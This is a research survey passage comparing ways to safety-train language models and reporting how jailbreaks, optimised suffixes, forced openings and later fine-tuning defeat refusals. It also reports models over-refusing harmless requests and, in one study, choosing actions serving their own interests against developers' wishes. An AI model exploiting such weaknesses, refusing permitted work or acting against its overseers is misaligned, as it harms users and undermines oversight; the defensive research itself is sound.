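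## Updating all the weights or only a few

Training only a small part of a model's weights usually preserves more of its general usefulness, but it hasn't made models more resistant to unfamiliar jailbreaks. In the most closely matched comparisons, models fine-tuned on every weight complied with fewer new attacks than models fine-tuned with a low-rank adapter on the same safety data. If updating more weights caused more harmful distortion, the opposite should have happened. Some of the fully fine-tuned models also refused harmless requests, though, so their low attack success rates don't prove that they had learned to recognise harm.

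### Full updates and adapters on the same safety data

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained three instruction-tuned models on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe replies, covering 15 kinds of attack. They compared three versions of this supervised training:

- full updates on the safety data alone
- full updates on a mixture that added 12,000 general instructions
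- an adapter, usually of rank 8, on the safety data alone

They then tested the models on jailbreaks from other datasets. Some of the techniques may still have appeared in the training data, because the training and test sets both include jailbreaks that circulate online.

The table gives attack success rates on two of the test sets (lower is safer), then scores on exam questions, mathematics and coding (higher is better), all in per cent.

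| Model and training | WildJailbreak attacks | SG-Bench attacks | Exam questions (MMLU) | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 40.05 | 36.63 | 70.43 | 71.2 | 80.94 |
| Full, safety only | 0.05 | 0.08 | 67.22 | 60.4 | 79.69 |
| Full, mixed | 16.25 | 2.26 | 68.84 | 61.4 | 79.94 |
| Adapter, safety only | 7.80 | 0.85 | 69.47 | 70.2 | 81.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 18.30 | 10.82 | 54.48 | 45.8 | 68.63 |
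| Full, safety only | 0.05 | 0.01 | 9.34 | 32.6 | 66.28 |
| Full, mixed | 15.30 | 3.17 | 63.41 | 42.0 | 64.63 |
| Adapter, safety only | 0.45 | 0.07 | 53.49 | 45.6 | 68.40 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 56.70 | 60.55 | 56.81 | 10.0 | 40.24 |
| Full, safety only | 0.00 | 0.02 | 6.25 | 0.4 | 38.96 |
| Full, mixed | 29.35 | 5.21 | 55.50 | 14.4 | 39.85 |
| Adapter, safety only | 7.15 | 0.06 | 53.36 | 12.6 | 40.21 |

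On the same safety data, updating all the weights gave a lower attack success rate than training an adapter in every case, including on a third test set, SALAD-Bench. The gap on WildJailbreak widened when Mou and colleagues used DPO instead of supervised training. With DPO, Mistral's attack success rate there was 0.05% with full updates and 40.00% with an adapter.

Adding general instructions preserved more ability but weakened the protection. Llama's rate on WildJailbreak was 15.30% after supervised training on the mixture, little better than its original 18.30%, and it rose to 21.15% after DPO on a mixture. Mou and colleagues recommend the adapter because it cut the WildJailbreak rate by at least 80% on all three models and mostly kept their other scores. A Qwen model with 14 billion weights showed the same pattern. Full updates on safety data alone cut its WildJailbreak rate to 0.10% but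 lowered its exam score from 75.49 to 45.18. With the adapter, the WildJailbreak rate was 6.10% and the exam score was 73.25.

### Lost knowledge or blanket refusal?

Forgetting can't explain exam scores as low as 6.25 for Mistral and 9.34 for Llama. The questions have four options, so a model that guessed a letter every time would score about 25. Mou and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it began with the right letter, so a refusal or any other opening counted as wrong. Both models also kept nearly all their coding ability. After full DPO on safety data alone, Llama scored 11.83 on the exam questions but kept its original mathematics score of 45.8.

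Much of the apparent collapse was therefore probably refusal or a change in how the models began their answers. When Mou and colleagues read some of the replies, they found these models often refused harmless instructions. Mistral's losses went further, since its mathematics score fell to almost nothing and full DPO roughly halved its coding score.

The near-zero attack rates for Llama and Mistral are poor evidence that full updates taught them to recognise harm more broadly, because a model that refuses everything stops every attack. The results also fit poorly with the feature distortion theorem, in which training changes a model too little outside the training data. Here, training on harmful prompts changed the models' answers to exam questions. The safety-only data contained no ordinary requests with helpful answers, so nothing in it discouraged the models from refusing such requests.

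Qwen is more informative because it still answered most exam and coding questions correctly while its attack success rate fell to 0.05%, so blanket refusal can't fully explain the drop. It might still have learned to refuse anything written in the style of a jailbreak. WildJailbreak includes harmless prompts in that style, and the share of them that each model refused would help show whether this happened.

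### Rank-one updates in reasoning models

Safety training often makes reasoning models worse at reasoning, an effect researchers call the "safety tax". Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tried to avoid it with adapters of rank 1, the lowest possible. They trained three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, on harmful requests followed by a one-line thought and a refusal. They tested safety with harmful requests from StrongREJECT and BeaverTails, and reasoning with competition mathematics (AIME 2024), graduate-level science (GPQA) and two coding benchmarks.

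The adapters made the models about as safe as full updates did and kept their reasoning close to the original level. The slight losses included coding in the 14-billion-parameter model and mathematics in the 8-billion-parameter model. Full training had changed the 14-billion-parameter model along many directions in most layers, with a stable rank (a measure of how many directions carry most of a change) of about 40 to 100. Higher-rank adapters gave no better trade-off between safety and reasoning than rank-1 adapters, so most of those directions were probably unnecessary for refusing these requests.

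Xue and Mirzasoleiman narrowed the update further in the 14-billion-parameter model. Each of its feed-forward blocks has three weight matrices, called the gate, up and down projections. Training an adapter on the up projection alone worked as well as training it on all three, and better on the coding tests. Training it on the down projection alone did noticeably worse. Adapters in layers 17 to 32 of the model's 48 layers gave a better trade-off than adapters in layers 5 to 20 or 25 to 40.

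Part of the safety tax also seems to come from refusals. The usual coding test begins each answer with a line that introduces a finished program. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed that line because it made fully trained models write code when they would otherwise often have refused. They suspect the line explains an earlier study's surprisingly high coding scores for a fully trained model. Those scores suggest that the model could still program.

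These experiments provide no evidence about new attacks, because Xue and Mirzasoleiman left out jailbreaks, reasoning that resisting them usually takes other defences, such as separate detectors. The adapter did not give a good trade-off on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model without reasoning training.

They explain both results with a linear model that already performs a base task and then learns a safety task on separate input directions. Full training loses the base task completely. With an adapter of rank $r$, the error on the base task is at most about

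$$C\cdot\frac{r-r_{\text{ft}}}{d_{\text{base}}}$$

where $C$ is the error of a model that always outputs zero, $r_{\text{ft}}$ is the rank that the safety task needs, and $d_{\text{base}}$ is roughly the number of directions that the base task uses. The bound applies when $r$ is at least $r_{\text{ft}}$. If safety needs rank 1 and the adapter has rank 4, the limit is 2.5% of $C$ for a base task with 118.5 effective directions, but 19% for one with 15.5. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suggest that reasoning uses many directions and simple instruction following uses few. That can't be the full story, because Mou and colleagues' adapters worked well on larger instruction-tuned models.

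In Kumar and colleagues' theorem, the model keeps its old features in unfamiliar directions because the training inputs have no component there. Xue and Mirzasoleiman instead assume a little random noise in those directions. Because the noise is unrelated to the right answers, full training gradually removes the model's use of those directions, which erases the ability that relied on them. Any spare rank in an adapter has the same effect. The erasure takes longer when the noise is smaller. Their result describes training that has run to completion, whereas real safety training stops after a few passes through the data, so it falls somewhere between the two theories.

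### Choosing which neurons to train

*NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test of new attacks because its training data contained no jailbreaks. The data consisted of about 10,000 plainly worded harmful requests, such as "How to make a bomb?", and as many harmless reasoning questions. The test set was 1,000 jailbreak prompts that use role-play, obfuscation and indirect instructions.

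Their method looks for neurons, here single outputs of a feed-forward layer, that already respond to harm:

1. Run harmful and harmless prompts through the model and record each neuron's strongest response to each prompt.
2. In each layer, train a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, and keep the neurons to which it gives unusually large positive weights.
3. Group neurons that respond to similar prompts, and train one shared change for each group while everything else stays frozen.

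The next table shows averages over ten text models. All three kinds of training used the same examples and ran for five passes.

| Weights trained | Number trained | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 0 | 44.5% |
| All | 7.6 billion | 1.0% |
| Rank-1 adapter | 4.1 million | 7.6% |
| Selected neurons | 0.4 million | 1.1% |

Full training on plain requests transferred almost perfectly to disguised ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that updating all the weights leaves a model exposed to attacks missing from its training. Full training also beat the adapter on nine of the ten models. Half the data consisted of reasoning questions with helpful answers, which discouraged blanket refusal. But those questions look nothing like harmful requests, so a model could fit the data by refusing anything that looked risky.

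Training only the selected neurons matched full training while updating far fewer weights. The choice of neurons evidently matters, because SN-Tune, an earlier method that also trains selected neurons, updated 116 million weights on average and left the attack success rate at 50.4%, higher than with no training.

*NeuroBreak* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead selected neurons by how much their weights affect the model's refusals of jailbreaks, excluding those that also matter for ordinary text. Updating 0.2% of the weights in Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave stronger overall protection than a LoRA. Full training also achieved low attack success rates but reduced a general ability score from 0.61 to 0.58. Training and testing used the same five kinds of attack, so these results don't cover new ones.

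In a case study with the same system, a security researcher gave extra weight to neurons that had switched from suppressing harmful content to promoting it during successful jailbreaks. The model then resisted all five attacks better but refused many more harmless requests, so a narrow update doesn't prevent over-refusal by itself. Concentrating on a subset of those neurons reduced the over-refusal.

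It may be impossible to separate safety completely from other abilities at the level of individual neurons. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) found that relatively few neurons account for safe behaviour, but that they overlap heavily with the neurons responsible for helpfulness. It identified the safety neurons in models trained by changing very few parameters, and leaves open how updating all the parameters would affect them.

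### Do adapters keep safety in a separate subspace?

Mou and colleagues argue that adapters preserve ability because their changes use input directions that the original weights hardly use. They test this with singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as $W = USV^\top$. The columns of $V$ are the input directions to which the matrix responds, ordered from strongest to weakest response. Let $V_0$ hold these directions for the original weights $W_0$, and $V_\Delta$ those for the change $\Delta W$ from safety training. If

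$$V_\Delta^\top V_0 \approx 0$$

then an input splits into a part $x_0$ that only the original weights act on and a part $x_\Delta$ that only the change acts on:

$$(W_0+\Delta W)(x_0+x_\Delta)\approx W_0x_0+\Delta W x_\Delta$$

Mou and colleagues compared the eight strongest directions of each matrix and found that the largest similarity was typically below 0.1 for adapters and above 0.4 for full updates. Adapters trained on finance or code overlapped more than the safety adapter and damaged general ability more.

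Eight directions are too few to show separation. A layer with 4,096 inputs normally responds to all of them to some degree, so a change can avoid the eight strongest directions and still act on inputs the layer uses. The adapters' low similarity is also close to what chance would produce. If the eight directions in each set were random, the largest of the 64 similarities between them would be about 0.04, and the largest across a whole model would be higher. The strong overlap for full updates is more informative, because it suggests that full training altered directions the model relied on heavily.

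Even that difference depends on the measure. Xue and Mirzasoleiman compared updates with the original weights in four ways, covering both the inputs and the outputs of each matrix. Adapter updates overlapped less with the original weights in most parts of the 14-billion-parameter model, but sometimes only slightly. Penalizing the overlap during training made little difference, whatever the penalty's strength. Removing the overlap with the 64 strongest directions after training lowered safety, so they scaled up the rest of the update to compensate. This improved the trade-off between safety and ability on AIME and GPQA, but improved it only slightly on one coding test and worsened it slightly on the other. These mixed results suggest that separation is not the main reason adapters preserve ability.

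A direction unlike any in the original matrix can still cause forgetting. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) found that adapters often add strong directions of this kind, which they call intruder dimensions, while full fine-tuning almost never does. In a Llama-2 model trained on mathematics, they shrank the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size. This undid a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. Shrinking original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse. Shuttleworth and colleagues did not study safety training, and they measured each matrix's output directions, while Mou and colleagues measured input directions.

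In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) asked whether the directions that safety training changes most are specific to safety. They took the strongest directions from the safety updates of five Llama and Qwen models, then fine-tuned the models further on either mathematics problems or harmful answers. In both cases, keeping only the part of the new update along those directions preserved more of its effect than keeping an equally large random part. The directions therefore strengthened both mathematical skill and harmful behaviour.

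They also trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data, then removed the part of the update that lay along the safety directions. Harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together. These findings undermine the conclusion that an adapter isolates safety, but they don't strictly contradict Mou and colleagues' measurements, because an update can avoid the original matrix's strongest directions and still use directions that help with any new task.

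### Learning rate, data and distance

Full and low-rank training rarely differ only in how many weights they update. Mou and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001 for full training and one ten times higher for adapters, because high rates caused forgetting in full training and low rates made adapters learn slowly. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used 0.00005 for both, 50 times Mou and colleagues' rate for full training. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's fully trained models might have kept more reasoning ability at a lower rate.

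The learning rate can reverse a comparison between adapters and full fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that adapters usually caused less forgetting, even when both methods learned the new task equally well. At high learning rates, however, adapters caused more forgetting, and accuracy on the new task didn't reveal it. A fair comparison would therefore try several learning rates for each method. Xue and Mirzasoleiman similarly account for training time by plotting safety against reasoning after every pass through the data, so that a method doesn't look better only because of when its training stopped.

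The choice of data matters just as much. In their main comparison, Mou and colleagues never trained an adapter on the mixed data, so the adapter and the model fully trained on the mixture differ in both the number of weights updated and the data used. In separate experiments that updated all the weights, they varied the general data. LIMA, a small, carefully written set, gave the largest safety gains and the largest losses of ability, while samples from a bigger collection, OpenOrca, gave less of both. LIMA has about 1,000 examples and the OpenOrca sample had 10,000, which may explain much of that difference. Increasing the OpenOrca data from 4,000 to 20,000 examples also improved ability but reduced safety.

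In most layers, Mou and colleagues' adapters moved the weights further than full training did, so an adapter doesn't necessarily make a small change. Compared with full updates, supervised adapters moved the features less for harmless instructions and more for jailbreaks. That is roughly what a developer would want, but the adapters still let more attacks through than full updates on the same data.

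### The missing probe-then-tune test

No study seems to have tried probe-then-tune in safety training, whether for chat models, guard classifiers or reward models. An adapter is not a substitute, because it changes the features from the first steps of training without preparing the head beforehand.

The closest evidence comes from ordinary text classifiers. Tomihari and Sato trained classifiers on the Amazon dataset and tested them on three other sentiment datasets. Probe-then-tune was more accurate than plain fine-tuning on the other datasets and more accurate than LoRA on Amazon. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) applies only the probing half of the method to safety. Its linear classifier, which reads a chat model's hidden states, still detected harm after further fine-tuning had removed most of the model's refusals. The hidden states evidently held features that a simple head could use, but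 the study doesn't include tuning the model from that head.

A guard classifier with a new head would be a good place to start, because the theorem applies to it directly. The experiment could run as follows:

1. Attach an untrained head to a pretrained language model and collect harmful and harmless prompts in plain English. Keep several kinds of attack, such as translations, ciphers and role-play, out of the training data.
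2. Train five versions on the same prompts: the head alone, all the weights from an untrained head, all the weights from a probed head, and an adapter from each of those two starting heads.
3. Try several learning rates for each version, and choose between them without using the held-out attacks.
4. Set each classifier's threshold so that all five block the same share of harmless prompts, including risky-looking ones. Then count the attacks that each one misses.
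5. Measure how far the features moved for familiar harmful prompts and for the held-out attacks.

Unless the versions perform equally well on familiar data, a method can look robust just by being better overall. In a matched comparison by Kumar and colleagues, fine-tuning and probe-then-tune both scored 97.2% on familiar images, but on unfamiliar ones fine-tuning scored 81.8% and probe-then-tune scored 90.2%.

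If the probed head led to fewer missed attacks and more even feature movement, distortion would be a likely cause of the original weakness. If training the head alone did just as well, the pretrained features would already be good enough and tuning them would be unnecessary. Equal results for every version would suggest that narrow data caused the weakness. The same design would work for reward models, using pairs of answers instead of single prompts and testing on unfamiliar kinds of unsafe answers.

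A chat model is harder to test this way. Its output layer helps choose every word, so training only that layer to begin replies with "I cannot" could affect harmless replies too. An experimenter would have to include ordinary conversations in the probing stage and check for over-refusal before tuning any other weights.

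## Adding safety early, late or in rounds

Adding safety data during pretraining usually makes a model harder to attack than adding it only afterwards. Models trained on safety data from the start of pretraining separate harmful text from safe text most cleanly, but models that start on it later in pretraining often resist attacks as well or better. Most of these experiments changed the amount of safety data as well as its timing. After pretraining, models trained on new jailbreaks in three rounds ended up easier to attack than models trained on them all at once. One model lost half its accuracy when it was given safety training after reasoning training.

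### When to start during pretraining

Sam and colleagues began training three of their models on safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. Before that point, the models trained only on documents that a classifier had rated harmless. A fourth model trained on such documents throughout.

The safety data came from harmful web pages. A Llama model rewrote most of them to explain their dangers, and turned the worst into essays on ethics or conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. In some runs, harmful documents also contained a special token, the harm tag, at random points. All four versions of the model then went through the same instruction tuning, which included refusals.

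The harm tag makes possible a search method called SafeBeam, which extends ten candidate replies in parallel and at each step discards the half with the highest predicted probability of being followed by a harm tag. Ordinary sampling picks each token at random from the ten most likely ones. The best time to start safety training depended on which of these methods generated the text.

| Test | Safest start, ordinary sampling | Safest start, SafeBeam |
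|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Optimised attack suffixes | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

Under ordinary sampling, the model trained only on harmless documents was the least safe after pretraining. Timing had its clearest effect after the mathematics training. For ordinary sampling in that test, Sam and colleagues report the best starting point as 20% in one place and as either 0% or 20% in another, so a short delay probably made little difference.

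The suffixes are the study's closest equivalent to a new attack. Sam and colleagues optimised them against each model for 500 steps to make its reply begin with "Sure". Under ordinary sampling, no start time protected a model better than any other. Under SafeBeam, the 20% and 60% models were much more robust than the other two. But the suffixes were not optimised to lower the probability of a harm tag, so an attacker who knew about SafeBeam might do better.

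Adding safety data early did not reduce general ability. The model that received safety data from the start of training averaged 37.2% on seven benchmarks, compared with 36.7% for a start 20% of the way through, 35.6% for a start at 60%, and 36.1% for training on harmless documents only. Much of the difference came from a trivia test, on which the 0% model scored 12.7% and the 60% model 5.8%. Models with early starts also refused slightly fewer ordinary requests under standard sampling, but slightly more under SafeBeam.

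### Better features without better refusals

Sam and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to tell harmful web text from safe text using each model's final-layer features. The earlier a model's training included safety data, the better the classifier worked. The effect was slight without harm tags and much larger with them.

A model's robustness depends on more than how clearly its features represent harm. The 0% model had the clearest features but wasn't the safest in every test. It was the safest against plain harmful requests under SafeBeam, which works much like the linear classifier. The output layer computes the probability of a harm tag directly from the final features, and the search acts on it. Under ordinary sampling, the model has to turn its recognition of harm into a refusal by itself, and clearer features evidently don't guarantee that this step, known as refusal routing,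 works.

The classifier's success is also limited evidence about attacks. It was tested on web pages rather than jailbreaks, so its success doesn't show whether the features of a disguised request reveal the harm. Its labels came from the same scoring rubric that determined which documents received harm tags, so models trained with early tags had already been trained to make almost exactly the distinction the classifier measured. Sam and colleagues did not compare how far instruction tuning moved the features of familiar and unfamiliar requests, which a test of feature distortion would need.

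They suggest, as a hypothesis for later work, that a model trained on safety data before it has learned much language may pick up only shallow rules, while a model with some general knowledge can build safety into that knowledge.

### Timing or quantity?

Three of the models trained on a mixture that included safety data, for 600, 480 and 240 billion tokens. Sam and colleagues point out that more of this data did not always make a model safer, so quantity alone can't explain the results. But a middle amount could be best regardless of when it is added. To separate the effects of amount and timing, an experimenter could give every model the same safety documents and change only their position in pretraining.

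Each start time also appears to have been tested with only one pretraining run, because the reported variation comes from sampling replies repeatedly. According to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), models trained by the same recipe differ in which prompts break them, and they differ even more when the safety data in supervised fine-tuning changes. Overall attack success rates may vary less than results on individual prompts, but small gaps between single runs could still be chance.

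Sam and colleagues took their safety data from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), which measured the contribution of each kind of data. Every model had 1.7 billion weights and was trained on safety examples during instruction tuning and then on mathematics problems. The final attack success rate was 38.8% with ordinary web text in pretraining and 43.8% with only the safest pages. It fell to 33.6% with rewritten harmful pages added, 25.1% with refusals added, 20.0% with the ethics essays added, and about 8% with harm tags as well.

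Before instruction tuning, the attack success rate was 44% for the standard model and 11% for the safety-pretrained one. After instruction tuning, all the models looked about equally safe until the mathematics training. These tests mostly used plain harmful requests, so they measure how well safety survives further training more than how well it transfers to new attacks.

Maini and colleagues also added harm tags only during instruction tuning. The rate after mathematics training was then about 30%, which they contrast with 8% when tags were added in pretraining. But the 8% model apparently also had the rewritten pages, refusals and essays, while the 30% model had ordinary pretraining, so the two differed in more than when the tags were added. Compared with similar models without tags, late tags cut the rate from 38.8% to about 30%, and early tags cut it from 20% to 8%. Early tags still worked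 better, but the model trained with them also saw far more tags.

### Practising safety judgments throughout

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested pretraining and post-training separately and together. They split documents into short segments, judged each one with a small classifier, and inserted a "safety reflection" after it. The reflection read either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with the type of harm. An end-of-text marker followed every "Unsafe" to teach the model to stop there. They could also put similar reflections into the answers used for supervised fine-tuning.

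Their main models had 1.7 billion weights and were trained on 100 billion tokens. The table gives the percentage of replies that complied with a harmful request under two sets of optimised suffixes and under forced 20-character openings.

| Reflections in | Suffixes, DirectHarm4 | Suffixes, AdvBench | Forced openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 21.2 | 35.7 | 64.2 |
| Pretraining only | 22.4 | 60.2 | 65.5 |
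| Post-training only | 4.9 | 7.4 | 17.7 |
| Both stages | 2.9 | 1.6 | 7.5 |

Adding reflections only in pretraining gave no protection, presumably because fine-tuning on answers without reflections taught the model to leave them out. Reflections in post-training alone provided most of the benefit, and including them in pretraining as well cut the remaining successful attacks by 41% to 79%.

Part of that help came from better recognition of harm. The model with reflections in both stages caught 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% for the model with reflections only in post-training. But the first model's "Unsafe" verdicts were slightly less accurate (94.9% against 97.8%). It was also less likely to stop making reflections during an attack. The suffixes test transfer better, because the fine-tuning data included examples of recovering from a harmful opening.

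As in the other pretraining studies, the earlier start came with much more data, and the amount clearly matters. In smaller models, forced openings succeeded 21.2% of the time when reflections came every 100 words and 39.4% when they came every 300. The advantage of pretraining held from 135 million to 4 billion weights. But among models with reflections only in post-training, the larger ones were better at recognising harm, so they may have less need for reflections in pretraining.

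Li and colleagues also investigated why removing harmful text isn't enough. They built an artificial world in which drugs cause health outcomes, and classed questions about what a drug does as harmless and questions about which drug causes heart failure as harmful. A small model trained without any answers to the harmful questions still answered them in 30.6% of forced-opening attacks, because it could work backwards from what it had learned about each drug. Deleting every mention of a dangerous outcome nearly stopped the attacks from working but lowered accuracy on harmless questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

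Adding reflections to the same pretraining data, without deleting the dangerous outcomes, reduced the success rate of forced openings to 7.6% and kept accuracy at 75.0%. When the reflections appeared only in post-training, the success rate was 44.2%. In this world, the model had the knowledge to answer the harmful question in both cases, but adding reflections during pretraining made it much better at stopping itself.

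Li and colleagues found that Maini and colleagues' released model was less helpful with ordinary requests than two models of their own. They rated its replies as helpful 88.7% of the time, compared with 93.7% for their standard model and 96.0% for their model with reflections. It declined, for example, to write a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style on the grounds that this would be culturally inappropriate. Maini and colleagues had missed this drawback in their own tests, where safety pretraining did not make models less helpful with harmless requests on sensitive topics.

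Reflections didn't make the model permanently safe. After fine-tuning on harmful answers, it complied with 79.5% of harmful requests. The rate was 7.0% when the provider mixed a few original training examples into the data and made each reply begin with a reflection.

### Does an early start leave a deeper mark?

Some developers hope that training a model on descriptions of good behaviour before post-training will influence what it does in situations that post-training never covers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added synthetic stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems to the training data of a model with 6.9 billion weights. They tested it on scenarios with two possible actions, one of which served the AI's own interests against its developers' wishes. The model chose that action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the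 extra documents. When both models had received the same post-training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 9% and 34%.

Most of the benefit remained when Tice and colleagues added the documents only in the last tenth of training before post-training. They also trained a model on extra documents about AI systems behaving badly. After post-training, it behaved better than the model trained without extra documents, but worse than the one trained on documents about good behaviour. Sam and colleagues similarly found that training only on harmless text gave the least safe model. Some exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training.

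A much larger experiment suggests that late training can easily override what came before. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used models of up to 110 billion weights and an invented task, choosing crews for trading ships. They first trained the model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who followed a charter of rules even when it cost money, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the highest profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit lowered that to 13%.

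After fine-tuning, the model could still recite the charter and stated a preference for rules over profit about as often as before. Fine-tuning had left this knowledge intact but changed how the model used it. Similarly, Li and colleagues' pretraining reflections had no effect when fine-tuning didn't use them.

In another experiment, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on demonstrations of only five of the charter's seven rules, then measured compliance with the other two. Reading about all seven before fine-tuning raised the largest model's compliance with those two from 19% to 53%, and a 27-billion-weight model's from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two rules without showing anyone following them. By analogy, a model that has only read about a kind of attack may resist it less reliably than one that has seen examples of refusals. However, none of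 these tests used jailbreaks, and the models had no reason to be wary of the person giving instructions.

### New jailbreaks in three rounds

Mou and colleagues simulated repeated patching by dividing the 15 kinds of jailbreak in their safety data into three groups and adding one group per round. The table shows attack success rates (in per cent) on WildJailbreak, alongside their earlier results for training on all 15 kinds at once.

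| Model and training | Original | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, adapter, supervised | 40.05 | 32.55 | 21.70 | 14.55 | 7.80 |
| Qwen, all weights, DPO | 40.05 | 33.45 | 22.90 | 21.35 | 15.95 |
| Llama, adapter, supervised | 18.30 | 10.80 | 5.75 | 1.50 | 0.45 |
| Llama, all weights, DPO | 18.30 | 12.30 | 10.70 | 8.65 | 6.45 |

Three rounds of training always ended with a higher attack success rate than one round on all the data, and the same was true on the other two test sets. For example, Qwen's adapter finished at 3.20% on SALAD-Bench after three rounds and 1.24% after one.

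This would be good evidence against training in stages if the two kinds of training were otherwise the same. Both used examples from the same collection, but Mou and colleagues don't say how many examples were in each group, how many training steps each round had, or whether later rounds repeated earlier examples. Each new round of DPO would also normally compare the model with a new reference copy.

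Judging by the ability scores, three rounds of training seem to have changed the models less than one round did. Llama originally scored 54.48 on exam questions. After DPO on all its weights, it scored 44.65 with three rounds and 11.83 with one. Qwen also kept more of its mathematical ability with three rounds. A smaller total change to the model could explain both the weaker protection and the smaller loss of ability, even if the order of the data had no effect.

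The adapters used supervised training and the full updates used DPO, so the experiment also doesn't show that adapters suit repeated patching better. Mou and colleagues present it as showing this, because the adapters ended with lower attack rates and Llama's exam score fell less with them. But in the single-round tests, full updates had protected better whenever both used the same method.

If later rounds distorted features that earlier rounds depended on, old attacks should start working again. There is no sign of this, since the overall attack success rate fell after every round. A direct test would be to retry the first group's attacks after the third round and compare the results with those for a model trained on all three groups together for the same number of steps.

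### Reasoning first, safety last

Developers usually train reasoning models for safety after training them to reason, because reasoning training tends to undo earlier safety training. Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain that safety is hard to protect during reasoning training because the data contain little harmful material to filter out, and because limiting how far the weights can move interferes with learning to reason.

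In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the drawbacks of this order. They trained all the weights of s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 32 billion weights, on 1,000 safety examples for five passes. One set paired harmful requests with a short, fixed thought and a refusal. The other, SafeChain, contained long reasoning about each request. All figures are percentages.

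| Training so far | AIME mathematics | GPQA science | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| Then reasoning | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then short refusals | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Or then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Each training stage damaged what the previous one had achieved. Reasoning training more than tripled the rate of harmful answers. Training on short refusals then left the model worse at reasoning than it was before reasoning training. Training on SafeChain instead preserved much more of its reasoning ability, but left it nearly twice as likely to give harmful answers as the original Qwen model.

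Two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model showed similar losses with short refusals. After training on SafeChain, one scored only 1 point lower on the science test, but its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. The other scored 8 points lower and became no safer. Huang and colleagues suspect the first model lost so little because the SafeChain examples, written by a closely related model, resembled its own reasoning.

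*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax formally. If $\mathcal{J}_r(\theta_0)$ is reasoning performance before safety training and $\mathcal{J}_r(\theta)$ is performance afterwards, the tax is

$$\max\big(0,\ \mathcal{J}_r(\theta_0)-\mathcal{J}_r(\theta)\big)$$

For s1.1-32B, the safety tax is 30.9 points with short refusals and 7.1 with SafeChain. The definition attributes the whole loss to safety, but any training on 1,000 short, fixed thoughts might teach a model to think less. Training a second copy of the model on harmless questions with equally short thoughts would show how much of the loss has nothing to do with refusing. Huang and colleagues tested safety with plain harmful questions, so their results don't show whether either dataset helped against new attacks.

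Most proposed remedies keep safety training last but change how it works. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's rank-one adapters avoided most of the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that freezes the weights most important for reasoning. *SAVeR²* splits safety training into two phases. First, supervised training teaches the model to reason about safety. Then reinforcement learning on moderately difficult examples rewards it for answers that automatic checks can verify.

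A developer can also mix safety examples into the reasoning data. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) did this when retraining a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples. As few as 50 safety examples gave a low attack success rate with no loss on science or mathematics tests. An earlier study had used 1,000 safety examples in a separate stage after reasoning training.

That makes mixing look far more efficient, but the earlier study started from different models. The mixing study's safety examples also contained careful reasoning about written policies, unlike Huang and colleagues' short refusals, so they may have harmed reasoning less in any order. To test the effect of order, an experimenter would train copies of one base model on the same reasoning and safety examples for equal numbers of steps, with safety first, last or mixed in. The experimenter would then try attacks absent from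 all the data.

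## What later fine-tuning does to refusal

Training on harmless data after the safety stage can make a chat model answer most of the harmful requests it used to refuse. The model's features usually still separate harmful requests from harmless ones, at least when the requests are plainly worded. The largest change is in refusal routing, the later computation that turns recognition of harm into a refusal. Some researchers have found that safety features change too, but most of them measured something closer to the refusal itself.

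### A hundred harmless examples

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They gave some copies extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples, which cut the attack success rate on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, to 0%. Then they trained every copy on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. The table shows attack success rates in per cent after training either all the weights or a rank-32 adapter on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples.

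| Model | Before Alpaca | All weights, 100 | All weights, 5,000 | Adapter, 100 | Adapter, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
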